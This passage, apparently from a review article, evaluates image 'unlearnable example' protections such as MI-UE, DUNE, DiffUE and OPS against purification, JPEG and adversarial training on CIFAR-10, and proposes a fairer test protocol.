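A detector would greatly reduce the work. Suppose one picture in 10,000 carries a perturbation and the detector has the error rates that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured, missing 0.2% of perturbed pictures and wrongly flagging 0.2% of clean ones. Out of a billion pictures, it would flag nearly all of the 100,000 perturbed ones and about 2 million clean ones. Purifying the flagged pictures would take a single processor about two months. The false alarms would matter little to the scraper. They would matter much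 more if the police used such a detector to find people who hide from face recognition, because about 95% of the flagged pictures would carry no perturbation.

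## Protections designed to survive purification

EMN, REMN, TAP, LSP and AR date from 2021 and 2022, and the purifiers that defeated them appeared in 2023, so it is fair to argue that they failed because they weren't designed to withstand purification. A purifier makes a picture look more like the clean pictures its diffusion model learned from. A perturbation could survive this if it resembled something common in clean pictures, such as a change of lighting, or if it were broad enough to show through the noise the purifier adds. Two designs from 2026 rely on these ideas. Others keep the usual perturbation budget and use a pattern meant to work better within it.

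### Better patterns within the usual budget

MI-UE, a protection that Zhu and colleagues derived from their mutual-information account, adjusts its noise so that a network's features for each category are close together. With noise of 8/255, a size people rarely notice, it limited a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 10.0% accuracy. The table shows accuracy after each of three purifiers, and the bottom row shows accuracy for clean pictures put through the same purifier.

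| Training pictures | AVATAR | Guided purification | D-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-UE | 86.2 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| EMN | 86.6 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Clean | 89.2 | 92.3 | 93.3 |

MI-UE still lowers accuracy by about 8 points after guided purification or D-VAE, but by only 3 after AVATAR. An exploiter can try all three and keep the best result, so the protection should be judged by the highest accuracy, 86.2%. By that measure, the next-best protection (a variant of REMN that trains against random shifts) gave 88.6%, NTGA gave 89.2% and the rest gave more than 90%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this vulnerability may be an "intrinsic drawback" of unlearnable examples. They also varied the noise budget from 4/255 to 16/255, but reported only undefended accuracy, which stayed near 10% throughout, so those runs don't show whether stronger noise would survive a purifier.

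Liu and colleagues build their perturbations with nothing more than a linear classifier $f$. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, they choose the perturbation $\delta$, again within 8/255, to minimise

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),u\big),$$

where $u$ gives every category the same probability, KL measures how far the classifier's answer is from $u$, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. The first term makes the perturbation reveal the label by itself. The second stops the classifier from recognising what is left of the picture. The protector then publishes $x-\delta$.

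The noise kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20% under eight kinds of augmentation, including greyscale, which had restored accuracy on EMN to 89%. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 35.3% at quality 90 and 76.7% at quality 10, compared with 83.9% for clean pictures at quality 10. Adversarial training at 4/255 reached 83.4%, three points below its result on clean pictures. The main experiments do not test diffusion purification or orthogonal projection, although orthogonal projection removes the directions a linear classifier relies on and is the obvious countermeasure to try. Liu and colleagues accept that "there will always be ways for models to relearn" from pictures that keep their visual content. They count it as a practical victory if the exploiter has to spend the computation needed for adversarial training, but JPEG compression needs very little computation.

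*ARMOR* (2025) is designed to withstand data augmentation. Qin and colleagues had found that building UEraser's transformations into EMN weakened the protection even against ordinary training. ARMOR instead uses an algorithm to select which augmentations to build in, and adds a module to the stand-in network that relates distant parts of a picture. The paper reports success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and VGG-Face, and some robustness to adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists it as resistant to transformations, a separate category from resistance to purification. Resistance to rotated or recoloured copies is weak evidence that a protection survives purification, because a purifier redraws a picture's texture.

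*Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) uses a network to hide a second natural picture inside each protected one as the perturbation. Pictures in the same category receive similar hidden content, which becomes the shortcut. The design relies on shapes surviving augmentation, compression and adversarial training better than noise does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on CIFAR-10 in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Accuracy was 10.3% without a countermeasure, 49.4% under adversarial training, 81.2% with JPEG compression and 87.2% with ECLIPSE, a purifier that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on 2,000 clean pictures. That was ECLIPSE's best result on any of the 13 protections in the comparison. The denoiser may remove the hidden pictures so well because few clean photographs contain traces of another picture.

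### Patches, single pixels and tints

LSP's coloured patches were often the hardest of the older patterns to purify, partly because noise averages out over a patch. On CIFAR-10, AVATAR usually adds noise of about 41 brightness levels per colour value, which easily hides a change of 8. But the noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it averages out to about 5 levels over an 8-by-8 patch, while the perturbation shifts all 64 pixels together. The patch still shows faintly, and the denoiser may keep it as part of the picture. A tint across the whole picture shows much more clearly, because the noise averages out to about 1.3 levels over 1,024 pixels. Even a tint of 10 levels is some seven times larger than that. Clean photographs often have a warm or bluish cast, so a diffusion model has little basis for treating the tint as an error.

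OPS resists guided purification for a different reason, probably because the guidance pulls the altered pixel back towards its protected colour. In tests by Wang, Lu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, guided purification restored accuracy to only 58.6%, while plain AVATAR, which has no guidance, reached 87.9%. AVATAR's denoiser tends to repaint the altered pixel to match its neighbours, because isolated odd pixels are rare in clean pictures. Adversarial training failed completely, at 9.6%, because it shifted each colour value by at most 8 levels, while OPS may have shifted the altered pixel's values by 200.

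The exploiter can turn the guidance off, so this exception is a flaw in one purifier and gives owners little protection. Methods that use no outside data also defeat OPS. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 80.9% with JPEG and 89.0% with orthogonal projection. The altered pixel can also be noticeable. In an example from Wang, Lu and colleagues, it appears as a white spot on a horse's chest.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own protection, DUNE, combines a faint pattern with a tint. The pattern stays within 8/255 and works much like TAP, pushing each picture towards the category three places further down the list. The tint adds one constant to all the red values of a picture, another to the green and a third to the blue, with the same three numbers for every picture in a category. The protector computes both parts against five saved stages of a ResNet-18's training. The researchers also tested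 each part alone on CIFAR-10:

| Version | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | 12.8 | 77.5 | 9.8 | 80.7 |
| Tint only | 20.7 | 29.0 | 64.4 | 31.9 |
| Both | 12.5 | 24.4 | 11.9 | 31.2 |

Using both the tint and the pattern makes the protection harder to remove, because greyscale weakens only the tint, while JPEG compression and adversarial training remove only the pattern.

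DUNE's full design held accuracy to 26.7% against the purifier AVATAR, 39.8% against D-VAE and 57.5% against ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE probably does best because it also randomly turns some pictures grey. The D-VAE figure may overstate DUNE's protection, because the same runs restored accuracy to only 75.4% on EMN and 72.9% on LSP, compared with 88.8% and 90.0% in Wang, Lu and colleagues' tests. The researchers tried no purifier on ImageNet-100, where UEraser reached 49.2%, about the same as the 50% to 53% it reached on four older protections.

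### Changing what the picture shows

Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, leave the pixels alone and alter a compressed description of the picture. They use a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator with an encoder attached. The encoder $E$ turns a picture $x$ into a semantic code, 512 numbers that describe its overall content, and a separate code $x_T$ for local texture. The decoder $D$ rebuilds the picture from the two codes. The protector adds a small change $z$ to the semantic code and otherwise follows the recipe for EMN:

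$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|z\|\le\rho}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(D(E(x)+z,\;x_T)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $g_\theta$ is the stand-in network and $\rho$ limits the change. Meerza and colleagues describe the results as "gentle lighting shifts or subtle tone adjustments".

This method protects pictures with a generative model of ordinary pictures, the same tool that exploiters use in critics' attacks. That may be why it resists purification. A protected picture produced by one diffusion model already resembles the output of another trained on similar data, so the second model has little to correct.

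On CIFAR-10, DiffUE held a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.8% without a countermeasure, 14.0% with greyscale, 14.2% with UEraser and 17.1% with adversarial training at 4/255. Guided purification raised accuracy to 34.0%, compared with 90.3% for EMN in the same tests. DUNE did better against AVATAR, holding accuracy to 26.7%, but Meerza and colleagues tested only the guided purifier. DiffUE also held accuracy to 17.2% with JPEG compression, but this is weaker evidence because the compression was probably mild. Accuracy with EMN reached only 45.2% in that test, about half of what other groups found with JPEG.

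Meerza and colleagues showed 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators 20 sets of pictures each, including three made from the participant's own portraits. Participants rated the naturalness of DiffUE's pictures at 4.65 out of 5, against 4.90 for the originals, and considered 98.5% of each usable. They rated EMN's pictures at 3.76 and considered 56.5% usable, even though the study applied EMN at half its usual strength.

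The face experiment used classifiers trained to sort celebrity portraits by gender, and DiffUE lowered their accuracy to 50.2%, about the level of guessing. The experiment didn't test whether DiffUE keeps people anonymous, so a face recogniser might still learn who is in the pictures.

### How much of the resistance comes from larger changes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results for ECLIPSE suggest that whether a protection survives purification depends heavily on how much it changes the pictures. The purifier restored accuracy to between 82% and 87% on ten of the 13 protections. The exceptions were OPS at 61.5%, DUNE at 57.5% and CUDA, which blurs the pictures in each category with a different filter, at 34.2%. All three can change some or all colour values by much more than 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. When Liu and colleagues limited CUDA's changes to 8 levels, a network trained on its pictures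 with ordinary cropping and flipping reached 87.5%, so hardly any protection remained.

DUNE's tint has no 8/255 limit. The search penalises a tint only when it crosses thresholds on three measures of similarity. One threshold is a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255. The other two may be stricter, so the actual tints could be smaller. A uniform tint is much less objectionable than noise of the same size because viewers may take it for a camera setting, but the paper includes no study with viewers. The tint provides nearly all of DUNE's resistance to JPEG, and the older protections in the comparison kept their default limits, which do not allow a tint of that size.

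Meerza and colleagues tried to match DiffUE's changes to a pixel budget. They altered 50 of the 512 numbers in the semantic code of 2,000 pictures per dataset, measured the effect on the pixels, and chose a radius that gave a maximum shift of 4/255. That limit implies a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 36.1 decibels, but they report 32.9 on ImageNet. Their figure for EMN is also lower than its 8/255 budget allows, so the measurements may include some other change, such as resizing. Taken at face value, the measurements put DiffUE's typical error about a third below EMN's. That makes DiffUE the best evidence that a good design can resist purification without larger changes.

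### What the exploiter was allowed to know

The next table gives the highest accuracy any countermeasure reached on each design in these CIFAR-10 tests, excluding methods that use leaked pairs.

| Protection | Permitted change | No countermeasure | Most effective countermeasure | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | one pixel, by any amount | 13.7 | D-VAE | 89.5 |
| Deep hiding | a faint hidden picture | 10.3 | ECLIPSE | 87.2 |
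| MI-UE | 8/255 | 10.0 | AVATAR | 86.2 |
| Linear-classifier noise | 8/255 | 12.8 | adversarial training | 83.4 |
| DUNE | 8/255 plus a tint | 13.3 | colour normalisation, then JPEG | 68.0 |
| DiffUE | about 4/255 by calibration | 10.8 | guided purification | 34.0 |

AVATAR, guided purification and ECLIPSE all use matched outside data by default. Meerza and colleagues don't describe the data behind their purifier. A matched purifier is the right test of a claim that a protection survives, because an exploiter with less similar data will usually do worse. The papers don't show how the new designs would fare against an exploiter who has only dissimilar pictures. MI-UE fails against matched purifiers but might still be useful against such an exploiter.

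Only Wang, Zhang and colleagues include, in their main experiments, an exploiter who knows how the protection is designed. This exploiter first shifted the three colour channels at random and added random noise, but accuracy was below 30% on four kinds of network. Replacing the noise with adversarial training raised accuracy somewhat.

Two ordinary steps worked much better, reaching 68.0% accuracy. The exploiter normalised each picture's colour channels separately, which subtracts the average and so cancels a constant tint, and then compressed the picture with JPEG to remove the pattern. The same steps gave 79.2% to 81.9% on six older protections, so DUNE still protected somewhat better. Part of the tint may survive normalisation because it can't push very bright or dark pixels past the maximum or minimum brightness. The researchers didn't try normalising the colours and then purifying with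 AVATAR, which damages pictures less than JPEG does.

An exploiter with similar data could also attack the tint directly. The tint adds the same three numbers to every picture in a category, so the average colour of the protected dogs differs from that of ordinary dogs by roughly those numbers. With a few hundred unprotected dog pictures, the exploiter could estimate the tint well enough to subtract it. Someone with access to the protection tool could get a better estimate by protecting one picture and comparing it with the original.

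DiffUE's shortcut is harder to isolate because the directions in the semantic code that predict the label also describe real differences between classes, such as dogs and trucks. An exploiter with the same kind of autoencoder could encode the protected pictures and look for those directions, but removing them would damage what the exploiter wants to learn. Leaked pairs are probably the more serious threat. BridgePure restored accuracy on OPS-protected data to 93.3% with 500 pairs, but nobody has reported running it on DUNE or DiffUE.

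### Two readings of the record, and a fair test

A faint perturbation that survives every purifier may still be possible, since no theorem rules it out. DiffUE has come closest so far, using images that look natural to people. Even an imperfect design may make protected data harder to exploit. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* notes that purifiers restore images well but depend on complex models and outside data, which limits their use at large scale.

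Pessimists can point out that earlier protections withstood some countermeasures but not others. REMN withstood adversarial training but failed against JPEG. CUDA withstood ECLIPSE and JPEG, but a countermeasure that applies random matrix transformations to the pictures restored accuracy to 72.0%. Deep hiding withstood greyscale but failed against purification. DUNE's own paper describes steps that undo much of its protection without outside data. This pattern is likely to continue because an exploiter can keep a published picture until a suitable method appears.

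The evidence so far favors the pessimists. Each design that several groups have tested has lost most of its effect to some countermeasure. The two that still work are only months old and have been tested mainly by their own designers. There have been too few tests to settle whether DiffUE will fail.

A fair test would compare protections that cause the same amount of visible change, as judged by viewers, so that a new design can't score better just by altering the picture more. Testers would purify the protected pictures with a matched diffusion model, a broad one such as the ImageNet model, and D-VAE, which needs no outside data. They would adjust the noise level separately for each protection, because a level that suits EMN may be too low for a semantic change. They would also run clean pictures through each purifier, to distinguish surviving protection from damage caused by the purifier.

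The test should assume an exploiter who knows the design, has the tool, and can combine methods. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to separate routine processing, such as a platform's compression, from deliberate removal by someone who knows about the protection. They also warn that including a purification experiment does not prove resistance. They class three of the 48 methods in their table as resistant to purification, and only one of those protects against classifiers. The test should also include pretrained networks, because protections built for them, such as BAIT from Li and colleagues, address a different weakness. The score should be the highest accuracy that any of these exploiters reaches, because a real one needs only one method that works.

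Tests should also use pictures closer to those people want to protect. Neither DUNE nor DiffUE has a published purifier test on pictures larger than 32 by 32 pixels, or on faces labelled by identity. DUNE's tint may be a weak signal for faces, because a recogniser trained on clean photographs of many people in different lighting will already have learned to ignore overall colour. With DiffUE, a semantic change strong enough to hide who someone is might also make the portrait look like someone else, and the owner would have to decide whether it still counts as the same photograph.
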